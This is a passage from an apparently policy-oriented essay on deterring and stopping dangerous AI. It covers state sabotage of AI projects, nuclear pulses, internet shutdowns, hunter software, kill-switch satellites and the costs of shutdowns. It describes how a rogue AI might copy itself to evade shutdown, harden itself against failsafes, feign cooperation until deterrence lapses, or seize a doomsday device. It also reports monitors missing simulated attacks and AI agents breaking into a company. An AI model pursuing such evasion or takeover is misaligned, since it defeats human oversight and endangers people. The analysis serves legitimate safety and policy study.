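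Even with good information, a state has to decide what would justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose an "intelligence recursion" as the threshold, meaning AI research and development that runs entirely without people. A huge group of AI systems designing their successors by themselves would clearly qualify. But companies can give AI systems a little more of the work each month, and MIRI warns that there may never be a month in which an attack looks justified. A model trained to be better at ordinary programming will probably also become better at AI research, and its developers can improve it further after training.

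Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. The United States has hinted that it might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly how destructive, and nobody has used a cyberattack to bring down the US power grid. They are right that vague threats can work, but everybody would notice a nationwide blackout on the same day. If a company's AI systems went from doing 60% of its research to doing 70%, a foreign government might not find out for months, and its analysts might disagree about whether the change mattered.

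### Can it reach the project in time?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI projects are unusually exposed. Frontier data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that developers can't easily put them underground. The supply chains for advanced chips are also fragile. Protecting all this would take a lot of time and money, and a state that spent heavily on it would fall behind.

MIRI thinks attacks would delay a project but probably not stop it. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can go back to an earlier version if somebody interferes. Hardware is harder to replace, but MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have hit. In war games that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both kept making progress,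 but more slowly. MIRI acknowledges that the sample of games is small.

Mazarr, a researcher at RAND, goes further in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The kind of attack Hendrycks and Khoja describe would need far fewer targets if it aimed only to interrupt one training run. But the developer might still have its saved model and a second data centre, so an attacker that wanted to do more than interrupt the run would have to hit more targets.

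A delay could still be enough to prevent sole control. If state A is six months ahead and state B's sabotage delays it by six months, A loses its lead, although both states may still build a superintelligence. If A then delays B by six months too, A regains its lead. Sabotage that only delays a rival therefore works best for the state that is better at it, which might not be the state that is behind.

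Time is also a problem. MIRI worries that an AI that improves itself might advance too fast for a rival to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, superintelligence would arrive months to years after self-improvement begins, which would leave time to act. Mazarr expects progress to be slower still. He thinks superintelligence will come from many small steps, with some fields moving well ahead of others, and that no single step will let one country dominate.

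The argument seems to work only if the change is neither too fast nor too slow. B finds out too late if the change takes two weeks, but if it takes ten years, B has time to catch up or steal the technology and has little reason to risk a war. Delaney makes the same point, and thinks a transition lasting months to years would probably give China time to react. That range is plausible, but nobody can show in advance that a particular project will fall within it.

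### Would the other side believe it?

A threat to bomb a data centre is a threat to attack another great power. Delaney notes that China has given many "final warnings" without doing much to follow them up, so American leaders might think it was bluffing. China would also have to fear American retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state could prove it was serious by escalating one step at a time, and that attitudes will change as officials come to understand the danger. They point out that mutual nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930.

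They also argue that a bid for total dominance could count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. The RAND critics called the threat "unilateral and coercive". Bombing a data centre on this theory would raise the same difficulty under the UN Charter as the strikes in MIRI's draft treaty, but without a treaty to support it.

The political scientist James Fearon questions the premise of the threat. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, he argues that advanced AI will not free any country from the fear of nuclear retaliation. A surprise attack would have to destroy nearly all of the defender's nuclear weapons, nobody could test it realistically first, and the defender could use decoys or keep its command systems off any network.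 A country that came second in AI would therefore still be extremely difficult to conquer or coerce.

If Fearon is right, B should score more than 0 when A wins. Suppose B's nuclear weapons guarantee it 30. Disabling A's project also leaves B with 30, so B gains nothing by attacking, and A has no reason to believe B's threat to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think a superintelligence might defeat nuclear deterrence altogether. Fearon has good reasons for doubting this, but they are about how hard the task is for anyone, and it's difficult to be confident about what a much more intelligent planner could do.

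Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher writing in the same collection, adds that leaders act on what they believe. If Chinese leaders thought that an American company was about to make their missiles useless, they might attack even if Fearon was right. But Mueller also suggests that China might prefer not to attack, so that it could copy the technology once the United States had developed it and then put it to better use.

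### When uncertainty makes an early attack attractive

So far, B has known whether A is racing. Suppose instead that B is unsure and puts the chance at *p*. An attack now would certainly work and would leave B with 30, whether or not A was racing. If B cannot attack later, waiting gives it an expected score of 50(1 − *p*), because B scores 50 if A is holding back and 0 if A is racing. B therefore does better to attack once *p* rises above 40%, even though A may well be holding back.

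Imperfect intelligence could easily produce a figure that high. Suppose one state in ten in A's position is racing, and B's spies detect 90% of real races but also raise a false alarm about 10% of innocent states. Out of 100 such states, the spies would identify nine of the ten racers and wrongly accuse nine of the other 90. After an alarm, *p* would be 50%. B would attack, and half of such attacks would hit a state that had been holding back.

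B's decision changes if it can wait for clear evidence. Let *w* be the chance that a later attack would still work. Waiting is now worth 50(1 − *p*) + 30*wp*, so B attacks early only if *p* is above 20 ÷ (50 − 30*w*).

| Chance that a later attack would still work | B attacks early if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40% |
| 50% | 57% |
| 80% | 77% |
| 90% | 87% |

If a later attack would have a 50% chance of working, B no longer attacks after a single alarm. This result supports the stabilising measures that Hendrycks and Khoja propose. Inspections would reduce false alarms, and agreeing not to bury or scatter data centres would make waiting safer. It also shows how much stability depends on these measures. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues fear that without them there would be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near paranoia.

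Hendrycks and Khoja answer that racing towards superintelligence would create these dangers anyway, and that critics are blaming their proposal for the problem it is meant to manage. This reply is fair if states would otherwise sabotage AI projects without any rules, but less convincing if they would not otherwise think of sabotage, because announcing a doctrine of attacking AI projects could then create the fear it was supposed to control.

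### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Hendrycks and colleagues named their idea after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return. In both cases each side stays vulnerable, and a side that tries to win is supposed to bring disaster on itself.

Nuclear deterrence became stable because both sides had weapons that would survive a surprise attack, such as missiles on submarines. A president who received a false warning could wait, since the country could still hit back an hour later. MAIM, by contrast, requires each side's AI project to remain easy to destroy, and the side that waits too long may lose its ability to respond. Mazarr says this inverts the logic of the Cold War, and the table above suggests his concern is justified.

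Destroying a data centre is also far less terrible than destroying a city. That makes the threat easier to believe, but it also makes the attack easier to endure, because a country can rebuild a data centre.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept most of these differences. They say they used the nuclear parallel for teaching, and that American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme are a closer match. That comparison does show that states will sabotage and bomb a project they consider dangerous enough. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China or the United States could respond with nuclear weapons if the other attacked its data centres.

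### Whether to protect data centres

If MAIM is right, a government that puts its AI systems in bunkers or spreads them over many sites makes war more likely. But Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to disperse, conceal and defend their own so that neither is tempted to break the promise. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also argue for making American AI more resilient, partly to deter conflict.

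Both sides have a point, because protection has different effects at different stages. Once A's projects are so well protected that any attack would fail, B gains nothing by attacking. While A is still building those protections, B can see its chances of success falling, which gives it a reason to attack sooner. If the chance that a later attack would work fell from 90% to 50%, B would attack at a *p* of 57% instead of 87%. Protecting data centres is therefore most dangerous while the work is unfinished and B can see it progressing quickly.

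It is also expensive. Mueller notes in his chapter that a state pays for most defences in advance, and that an attacker can choose whatever remains unprotected. His other two ways of preventing an attack are to threaten retaliation and to make restraint more rewarding, for instance by sharing technology. Retaliation is hard to threaten when nobody can prove who was responsible. That problem may be getting worse, because the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so without orders from any government. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese laboratory in the same way, Beijing might reasonably suspect that Washington had taken the first step on the ladder.

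Governments may not yet see AI in these terms. MIRI asked in April 2025 why states were not already going beyond export restrictions to threaten or sabotage each other's AI projects. Mazarr suggests this is because American officials and company leaders assume they will stay ahead, while Chinese experts mostly expect a long competition in which using AI widely matters as much as building the best model. He thinks this could change if either side came to expect a sudden strategic defeat.

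## The case for a destructive last resort, including a kill-switch satellite

A state can plan to sabotage a rival's data centre because it knows where the building is, but an AI system that had copied itself onto machines in dozens of countries would leave no single place to hit. An off-switch for everything at once is attractive because it would not need a single target. The most dramatic version is a satellite kept in orbit to disable the computers below on command.

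No published proposal for such a satellite seems to go beyond a sketch. Nobody appears to have publicly explained what it would carry, who would command it or how it would distinguish a dangerous data centre from a harmless one. The most closely related work is a few ideas on internet forums and Vermeer's RAND study of last-resort options.

### Pulse emitters and fragile chips

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagined an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites, would become much more secure, and a network of non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse emitters would physically shut down any equipment that appeared to be running rogue AI agents. He gave this as a simplified example of a good outcome that many institutions could bring about together, in contrast to a "pivotal act", a drastic step by one person, organisation or AI system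 that changes humanity's course.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that the idea sounded mild only because it was vague. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. His own example of a pivotal act was to burn all GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models. He said he put it that way to be frank about how frightening such acts are.

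His questions are hard to answer. If an emitter fired at a suspicious machine in a country that had not agreed to the system, that country would probably regard it as an attack. Detection would be difficult even if every country agreed. A crude detector would destroy a lot of harmless equipment if its threshold for firing were low, and miss a careful AI if the threshold were high. A precise detector would need frequent updates to keep up with new AI systems, and each update would give hackers, or the AI itself, another way in.

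One forum user suggested making AI chips unusually vulnerable to an electromagnetic pulse, as a cheaper and simpler alternative to building shutdown controls into them. This would make a pulse more likely to work, but it would also make the chips easier for a terrorist or an enemy to destroy. Owners could shield the chips, and the pulse would still hit everything else nearby. A chip that stops because its licence has expired can start again the next day, so licensing looks like the better option even if it takes longer to design.

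### Why study a ruinous option?

The case for a destructive last resort is strongest when every gentler off-switch has failed. In this scenario, the AI has spread around the world, so no developer or data-centre operator can stop it. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) points out that an AI trying to avoid shutdown could copy itself to any other servers it had access to. The AI can also survive without people to maintain it, and is likely to kill most or all of them. Wrecking its own electronics would then be better for a society than extinction, because it might recover over several decades. *How to kill a rogue AI* suggests that, in the worst scenarios, destroying much of the digital world might be like the Russians letting Moscow burn to defeat Napoleon.

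How strong this case is depends on whether the option would work. Let *p* be the chance that the AI will kill everyone if nobody uses the last resort, including any doubt about whether the alarm is real. Let *s* be the chance that the last resort stops it, and *f* the share of humanity that the last resort itself kills. Without it, the expected share of people who survive is 1 − *p*. With it, the share is (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*(1 − *s*)). Using it saves more people only if

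*p* > *f* ÷ [1 − (1 − *f*)(1 − *s*)].

The table gives the lowest *p* that would justify using it.

| Share of people the last resort kills | 10% chance it stops the AI | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 18% | 11% |
| 30% | 81% | 46% | 32% |
| 50% | 91% | 67% | 53% |

Someone who cares about the generations that extinction would prevent should accept a lower *p* than these. But an option that kills 30% of humanity and has a 10% chance of working makes sense only if there is at least an 81% chance that everyone will otherwise die. Leaders in the first days of a crisis are unlikely to be that sure.

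Studying the options costs very little by comparison, and it could stop somebody from using a bad one. Vermeer told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without asking whether they would work or would cause as many problems as they solved. A president who first heard about a nuclear pulse during an emergency would have no time to check. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which players planned an American response to a worldwide attack by AI agents. One of their most pressing needs was to find out who or what was responsible.

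Vermeer studied what the United States could do by itself against a rogue AI. He examined a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown and software that fights the AI. He left out airstrikes on power plants and data centres because they would be hard to carry out on a global scale.

### A nuclear pulse

A very fast burst from a HEMP can create voltage spikes that upset or destroy electronics, and a slower part of the pulse can damage power lines and transformers. Vermeer concentrates on the fast burst because it might disable the AI's computers themselves, and treats damage to the grid mainly as a side effect.

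Four things would have to be true for this to make sense.

**The pulse would have to disable the computers.** Nobody knows whether it would, and Vermeer sees no practical way to find out short of setting off a real one. Walls weaken the pulse. A windowless building with metal siding, which many data centres resemble, cuts its strength inside about tenfold. Modern electronics also often have some protection against static electricity, which would help, though it is hard to predict how much. The pulse might therefore damage homes, shops and offices more than the large computing sites it was meant to destroy.

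**The attacker would need many weapons.** The pulse from one explosion can reach more than a million square kilometres, but it is weak over most of that area. Vermeer estimates that it exceeds three-quarters of its peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland. The contiguous United States covers about 8 million square kilometres, or about 80 times that area, which suggests 80 explosions. Vermeer's estimate is 50 to 100.

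The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land. Covering a tenth of it would take about 150 explosions, and covering all of it would take about 1,500, close to the number of nuclear warheads that the United States keeps deployed. Vermeer worked out these rough figures from a published diagram, and the numbers would fall if a weaker pulse turned out to be enough.

An attacker could use far fewer weapons by aiming only at known data centres. But anyone who knew which data centres the AI was using could probably cut their power instead. This seems to be the most serious problem with the idea, because a HEMP is only needed when nobody knows where the AI is, and that is when it takes the most weapons.

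**A HEMP would have to do more damage to the AI than to people.** If it left some of the AI's computers running, it could be worse than doing nothing, because people would have lost the electricity and communications they needed to fight the AI. An AI able to plan a takeover could presumably read about HEMPs beforehand. The forum post *AI takeover failsafes and their counters* calls a pulse "always viable, always catastrophic" and suggests that an AI might prepare for one with hardened computers, underground or underwater data centres, or computers in space.

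Estimates of the harm to people vary widely. Carnegie Council (2024) quotes a US congressional commission as warning that 326 million Americans, roughly the whole population at the time, "could not long survive" without the electronic systems that sustain them. The evidence on equipment is more reassuring. Vermeer cites experiments by the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, as showing that buildings and surge protectors can limit the damage. The experiments do not show how many people would die if a large grid stayed down for months, and an attack with dozens of weapons would be a far more severe test than any accidental blackout has been.

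**Other nuclear powers would have to hold their fire.** Russia or China would see American nuclear weapons heading for their territory, or exploding above it. Vermeer says this would look exactly like a pre-emptive nuclear strike unless the United States had talked to them and credibly signalled its intentions. Even American allies might retaliate. An American president could telephone Moscow and Beijing first, but would have to persuade them within hours that an AI was about to destroy humanity and that the United States was not using it as an excuse to attack. They might be easier to persuade if their own experts had already seen the same evidence and the governments had agreed in advance what to do.

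Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four conditions would hold, especially for a worldwide attack. If each independently had a 50% chance of holding, the chance of all four holding would be about 6%.

### Cutting off the internet

Shutting down the internet would do much less permanent damage. It might stop a rogue AI from copying itself to new machines and make it harder for copies in different places to work together.

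The main obstacle is that nobody controls the internet. Thousands of companies and public bodies run parts of it, with many alternative routes so that data can get through when one fails. There are more than 1,500 places where networks exchange traffic and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and the private networks of large technology companies. Vermeer concludes that physically disconnecting all of this in time would be impossible. Interfering with the shared systems that direct traffic might be more feasible, but the United States would need to control many organisations at once, including foreign ones, and a capable AI might find ways to communicate without those systems.

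A successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI. Existing copies would keep running, and people would have to find and remove them without using the internet to coordinate. Hospitals, banks, traffic control and the armed forces would also be trying to cope without it. Governments already shut down national networks for their own purposes, so building a quicker way to do it is risky.

Containment could still gain valuable time if people had plans ready, such as which sites engineers would search first and how they would talk to each other by radio. Vermeer concludes more broadly that preparing with other countries would give governments options that none of them has when acting alone at short notice.

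### Software that hunts a rogue AI

A more targeted approach is to use other software against the rogue AI. Vermeer describes two versions. "Digital vermin", an idea from his RAND colleague Edward Geist, would spread through computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needed. A "hunter/killer AI" would search for copies of the rogue AI and remove them.

Both involve a trade-off between power and control. To keep up with an intelligent opponent, the software has to adapt, act quickly and get into machines without their owners' permission. Those are the abilities that make a rogue AI dangerous. If designers restrict the software to keep it under human control, an unrestricted rogue AI may defeat it. Designers could give the vermin a kill switch for use after the crisis, but the rogue AI might discover the switch and use it first.

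The hunter's one real advantage would be that governments could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power from scattered machines. Vermeer thinks this might make up for the restrictions. He considers software tools more likely to work than his other options, but stresses that they are highly speculative.

He suggests trying hunting software first, then an internet shutdown to limit the AI's spread, and a HEMP only if everything else fails. The order matters because each step interferes with the one before. Hunting software needs network connections to reach its target, so cutting the internet would confine the software to the machines it had already reached. A HEMP might destroy the data centres running the hunting software but miss some of those running the AI.

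### Why one satellite is not a global switch

A single satellite would be a poor substitute for even the most extreme of these options. One nuclear explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about one fifteen-hundredth of the world's land. A satellite in low orbit spends most of its time far from any given target, and it could not be above all the hardware of a rogue AI running on three continents. A fleet could cover more ground, but it would be a large nuclear arsenal in orbit.

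A nuclear explosion in space would mostly destroy the wrong things. On 9 July 1962, the United States detonated a nuclear weapon high above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime. In Hawaii, about 900 miles away, the electromagnetic pulse put out around 300 streetlights, set off burglar alarms and damaged a telephone link, cutting off calls from Kauai to the other islands, according to a Wikipedia passage quoted in the forum thread *What you need to know about EMP weapons* (2025). Most of Hawaii's lights stayed on, but this is only weak reassurance because modern electronics may be more sensitive than those of 1962.

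The explosion did more damage to satellites. It filled the space around the Earth with fast electrons, which the planet's magnetic field trapped there long after the blast. Over the following months, the radiation damaged or disabled roughly a third of the satellites then in low orbit, including Ariel 1, Britain's first. It also contributed to the early failure of Telstar 1, a communications satellite launched the day after the test.

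Destroying the thousands of satellites now in orbit would barely slow most AI systems. Undersea cables carry more than 99% of internet traffic between continents, according to figures that Vermeer cites. A nuclear weapon detonated in orbit could therefore knock out navigation, weather forecasts and military communications while many of the world's data centres kept running and stayed connected.

This could change if AI companies move their computers into space. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) notes that several large technology companies have announced plans for data centres in orbit, mainly to use the stronger and more constant sunlight there. Radiation from a nuclear explosion could threaten those machines, but it would also threaten everyone else's satellites. An attacker trying to disable AI in space and on the ground would have to do enormous damage in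 both places.

A satellite could also stop AI without destroying anything, if chips were built to respond to its signals. Three satellites in high orbits above the equator could broadcast renewable licences to nearly every inhabited place, much as navigation satellites broadcast the time. The off-switch itself would be in the chips, and cables could also deliver the licences, so satellites would mainly be useful as a backup when the internet was down.

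### The law, and the weapon Russia may have built

Article IV of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans countries from placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in Earth orbit. The United States, Russia and China are all parties. The article makes no exception for a weapon with a good purpose, so placing a nuclear kill-switch satellite in orbit would be illegal. Governments could amend the treaty, and a party can leave it with a year's notice, but they would have to do either well before an emergency.

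A HEMP weapon launched from the ground would not breach Article IV, which covers weapons stationed in space, not missiles that pass through it. But the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which Enikos.gr's *ΝΑΤΟ* also mentions, bans nuclear explosions in space. The United States and Russia belong to it, but China never joined. A government might plead self-defence or necessity. In 1996, the International Court of Justice could not decide whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons in self-defence when its survival was at stake. Necessity would be a weaker defence, because it normally cannot excuse serious harm to other states' essential interests, and a global HEMP would harm those of nearly every state.

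The treaty does not ban every non-nuclear weapon in orbit. Stationing a satellite with a non-nuclear pulse weapon there might therefore be legal, though using it on another country's data centre would raise the same questions as an airstrike. In September 2026, the US air force secretary, Troy Meink, said that the United States had deployed weapons in orbit to protect its forces but gave no details, according to IBTimes UK's *NATO Pledges To Defend Space as Reports Warn of Russian Nuclear Satellite*.

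Russia may soon test the ban on putting nuclear weapons in space. In early 2024, the United States said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites. Vladimir Putin replied that Russia had always opposed putting nuclear weapons in space. That April, Russia vetoed a UN Security Council resolution, proposed by the United States and Japan, that would have reaffirmed the ban. The US Defense Intelligence Agency repeated the accusation in an October 2026 report. It warned that such a weapon could suddenly disable or degrade thousands of satellites and threaten both low orbits and the higher ones used for navigation and critical communications, according to UA.News' *US intelligence says Russia is developing a satellite for nuclear weapons*.

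On 23 November, three German news organisations reported that the satellite, called Sputnik-S, was already complete and in storage near Moscow. Early that month, Western intelligence agencies had warned that Russia could launch it within 60 days, and the German military's space command thought a December launch was possible, according to Meduza's *Western intelligence services say Russia could put satellite with nuclear warhead into* (2026). The Kremlin said the reports were hardly worth taking seriously. The Russian embassy in Berlin called them part of a propaganda campaign.

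The reports relied on unnamed sources, and IBTimes UK notes that nobody had independently verified them. The German government would neither confirm nor deny them. The 60 days are also an estimate of when Russia could launch, not evidence that it has decided to. The evidence that Russia has been working on such a weapon is somewhat better. Washington links the programme to Cosmos-2553, a satellite that Russia launched shortly before invading Ukraine in February 2022. Russia says it launched the satellite to test equipment under radiation. The satellite may have failed in late 2024.

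The expected effects resemble those of Starfish Prime on a much larger scale. Meduza reports an estimate that an explosion would disable about a third of the satellites in low orbit within hours or days. The rest would fail within months, according to Yeni Şafak's *NATO chief says defense pledge covers space as Russia reportedly readies nuclear*. Origo's *Putyin új fegyvere az egész világot térdre kényszerítheti* (2026) adds that the radiation could keep ruining satellites for years, presumably including replacements.

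The reactions also suggest how other countries would treat a kill-switch satellite. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said the alliance would defend itself in space, and an officer in Germany's cyber command proposed developing ways to neutralise hostile satellites. Rivals could not reliably check that an American nuclear satellite was there only to fight AI, so they would probably prepare to destroy it. A rogue AI might be able to use the weapons they built to do so.

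### The logic of a doomsday device

A weapon that is too destructive to use might still be useful as a threat. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND, imagined an extreme example called a "Doomsday Machine", a computer that would automatically set off enough bombs to destroy the Earth if the Soviet Union crossed a stated line. It would be a very frightening deterrent, but Kahn used it to show that fear is not enough, because nobody should accept a deterrent that could kill everyone through one failure.

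Such a device can deter people only if they know about it. In the film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union switches on a doomsday machine before announcing it, so the machine deters nobody and still destroys the world. People also have to believe that the device will go off. A president's threat to black out their own country sounds like a bluff, and the obvious remedy is to make the device trigger automatically. The device also has to be hard to stop, or an enemy will disable it first.

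A public trigger, automatic firing and protection against being disabled each make a mistake or an abuse worse. If the trigger is public, hackers know what to fake. If the device fires automatically, no officer can decide that an alarm is false, as officers have done with nuclear warnings. And if nobody can disable the device, even its owners can't stop it from being misused or firing by mistake.

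Small risks add up when a device is always on. A 1% chance each year of firing by mistake comes to 26% over 30 years. Even a 0.1% annual chance comes to 3%, which is a lot for a device that might cause the deaths of hundreds of millions of people.

An automatic trigger for rogue AI would probably be much less reliable than one for nuclear explosions, which are hard to confuse with anything else. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a test of the monitoring that Anthropic uses to catch misbehaviour by its own AI. The company ran 40 simulated attacks ten times each. The monitors caught eight of the 40 every time and missed half of the 40 every time. The attacks were meant to be difficult, but Anthropic had full access to the systems it was monitoring, whereas a doomsday device would have to judge unfamiliar systems on other people's computers.

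The device would also attract blackmailers. Its owner could demand almost anything from countries that had no defence against it. If the device were automatic, blackmail wouldn't require a hostile owner. A criminal group with a stolen model could threaten to release it and set off the device, which would turn a manageable AI incident into a threat against the whole world. Requiring several governments to approve the device's use would reduce these dangers, but it would also make the deterrent slower and less credible.

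### Could it deter an AI, or only its builders?

Governments could announce that they would use the device if any AI escaped human control. A company that was sure its AI would stay under control would expect the device never to fire, so it would carry on. A company that expected an escape to kill everyone would already have the strongest possible reason to stop. The threat would therefore add the most deterrence for companies that thought an escape was likely but not too serious, and it would deter them by making a survivable accident catastrophic.

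Governments could instead threaten to fire when somebody starts to build a superintelligence, whether or not it escapes. This would give builders who are confident they can contain it a reason to stop. But firing would punish every other country for what one did, so the threat would be much less believable than a threat to sabotage the project itself. The builder's neighbours might well decide to attack the device.

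Deterring the AI would be harder still. It would have to know about the device, believe the threat, care about being destroyed and have something to gain by behaving well. Suppose it values a successful revolt at 100, its own destruction at 0 and continued cooperation with people at *c*. If the device has a chance *d* of destroying it, revolting is worth 100(1 − *d*), so the threat works only if *d* is greater than 1 − *c*/100. When *c* is 50, *d* has to be above 50%, and when *c* is 10, above 90%. If the AI expected people to shut it down anyway, *c* would be 0, and no threat short of certain destruction would deter it.

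People could raise *c*, perhaps by promising to store the AI's weights safely instead of deleting them, though the AI would have to believe the promise. But if a deterred AI expected to spread to protected computers or find a weakness in the device, *d* would fall over time, and the AI could cooperate until the threat no longer mattered. This would look like successful deterrence from the outside. An AI that took control of the device could also use it to deter people from trying to shut the AI down.

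There is little research on any of this. Vermeer deliberately leaves out methods to deter, coerce or persuade a rogue AI, while saying that they are probably critical to an overall strategy. The forum post *To MAIM or not to MAIM* states as an assumption that nuclear weapons are not a suitable deterrent against superintelligence. The arithmetic above suggests this is roughly right, except for an AI that still depends on vulnerable hardware and has something to lose. *AI takeover failsafes and their counters* raises a less dangerous possibility, that communities able to live off the grid would be a deterrent because an AI could not win completely while they survived. They would lower the value of a revolt without anyone threatening a blackout, but only for an AI that needed a complete victory.

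## The case for resilience instead, and what a shutdown would cost

Communities that can live off the grid would cope better with many disasters besides an AI revolt. Supporters of resilience apply the same thinking to all of society. They would put most of their effort into surviving AI failures and AI-enabled attacks, because an off-switch might not work, might be used too late or might do more harm than the problem it was meant to fix.

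Frelinger and Mueller apply this to the rivalry between states over artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. Under their "AGI Rideout" strategy, the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces. They draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War's nuclear rivalry. They aim to avoid a strategic disaster whatever course AI takes and to leave later leaders as many options as possible, rather than to win the race to AGI or slow it down.

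In another RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) is more concerned with everyday accidents. He borrows the idea of "normal accidents" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however good their safety devices are, because their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw and too fast for anyone to isolate a fault. Jackson expects AI agents to make this worse, because companies are adding fast, unpredictable software to already complicated systems.

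Jackson concludes that countries should compete on AI's benefits minus the cost of accidents. Suppose AI brings a country benefits of 100 a year and accidents cost it 90, for a net gain of 10. A rival that adopts AI three years later, with the same benefits but 5% lower accident costs, gains 14.5 a year and overtakes the leader's total gains in under ten years. If accidents cost the leader only 10 a year, the rival would need more than 500 years to catch up. Greater resilience therefore lets a late adopter catch up quickly only if accidents are very expensive, and Jackson says their costs have so far been fairly modest.

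Resilience has a practical advantage over an off-switch because it usually works even when nobody knows who caused the problem. A bank that limits how much money an agent can move will lose less whether the agent is faulty, hijacked by a criminal or pursuing a goal of its own. Jackson's measures include kill switches for individual agents, but he thinks prevention alone will not be enough.

### Using AI and depending on it

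A service that uses AI for some of its work depends on it only if it has no working fallback, so that losing the AI would stop the work or make it unsafe. Surveys mostly measure use, but a shutdown would do harm mainly where services depend on AI.

Jackson cites a 2026 survey by the consultancy Deloitte in which almost a quarter of companies said they used AI agents "at least moderately", and only one in five had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The survey covered only companies that already used AI, and these figures don't show how many of them could manage without their agents.

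In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of British financial firms said they used AI, but only 2% of their AI applications made decisions entirely by themselves. The second figure may well have grown since.

In the power industry, AI helps forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms. Grid operators balanced supply and demand for decades without it, so losing AI forecasts should usually mean paying for more spare generation, not a blackout. Jackson is worried about systems that companies redesign so that they can't run without AI.

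Hospitals could become dependent more gradually. Suppose a radiology department reads 1,000 scans a day with AI, and its doctors could read 600 without it. A one-day shutdown would leave 400 scans unread, and the department might catch up. A two-week shutdown would leave 5,600 unread. If the hospital had already cut staff because the AI worked so well, the backlog would grow faster.

If a shutdown stopped the AI that companies use to find and fix security flaws, programmers could still repair software by hand, but more slowly. That delay could be dangerous because attackers could keep using open-weight models on their own machines.

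Defence is the hardest case to judge, because armed forces rarely reveal what they could do without a particular system. A shutdown in only one country would also leave its rivals' military AI running, so the harm would depend partly on what those rivals did next.

By late 2026, there was good evidence that companies and public services used AI widely, but much less evidence that essential services couldn't run without it. A more useful survey would ask hospitals, banks and power companies how long they could operate without AI, and at what share of their normal capacity.

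### What recent outages suggest

No government has shut down every major AI service, so accidental outages are the best available evidence of the harm that would cause. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 was closer to an ordered shutdown and lasted 18 days, but it took only two models offline.

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed millions of Windows computers. Staff had to repair each one by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some factories and ports closed briefly. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, checked hospital systems over the internet and detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals. Most services recovered within six hours, but about 8% were down for more than two days. At least 239 of the 1,098 services that failed were directly relevant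 to patient care, including fetal monitors and systems for viewing scans. The study could not show whether any patients were harmed. The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the failure cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion.

CrowdStrike's faulty update hit organisations everywhere at once, as a shutdown order would. But an order would leave customers' computers working, and the developer could restore the service centrally. The immediate damage from stopping an AI service would therefore probably be smaller than the damage from CrowdStrike's failure, though a long stoppage could do more. According to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, hospitals that have to use backup procedures after a cyberattack do so for more than 24 days on average, at an average cost of $10 million.

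The failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud-computing company, on 19 and 20 October 2025 lasted fourteen and a half hours and shows how hard it can be to restart a cloud service. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that two copies of an automated program interfered with each other and erased the internet addresses of a database service in Virginia. Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but by then the system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them. It tried to reconnect to them all, but each attempt timed out and the system stalled. AWS had no established procedure for this, so engineers held back new requests and restarted the system in parts. A backlog of network updates then made healthy machines look faulty, and automatic checks removed them from service.

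The outage also took down the messaging app Signal for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*. The insurance analysts CyberCube put insured losses at between $38 million and $581 million, which shows how rough such estimates are.

The AWS outage was milder than a shutdown would be, because servers that were already running stayed healthy. AI chips with renewable licences could have a similar problem when an ordered shutdown ended. If the licensing authority went offline for a month, millions of chips might request new licences as soon as it came back. The authority would need a queue, with hospitals and other essential users near the front.

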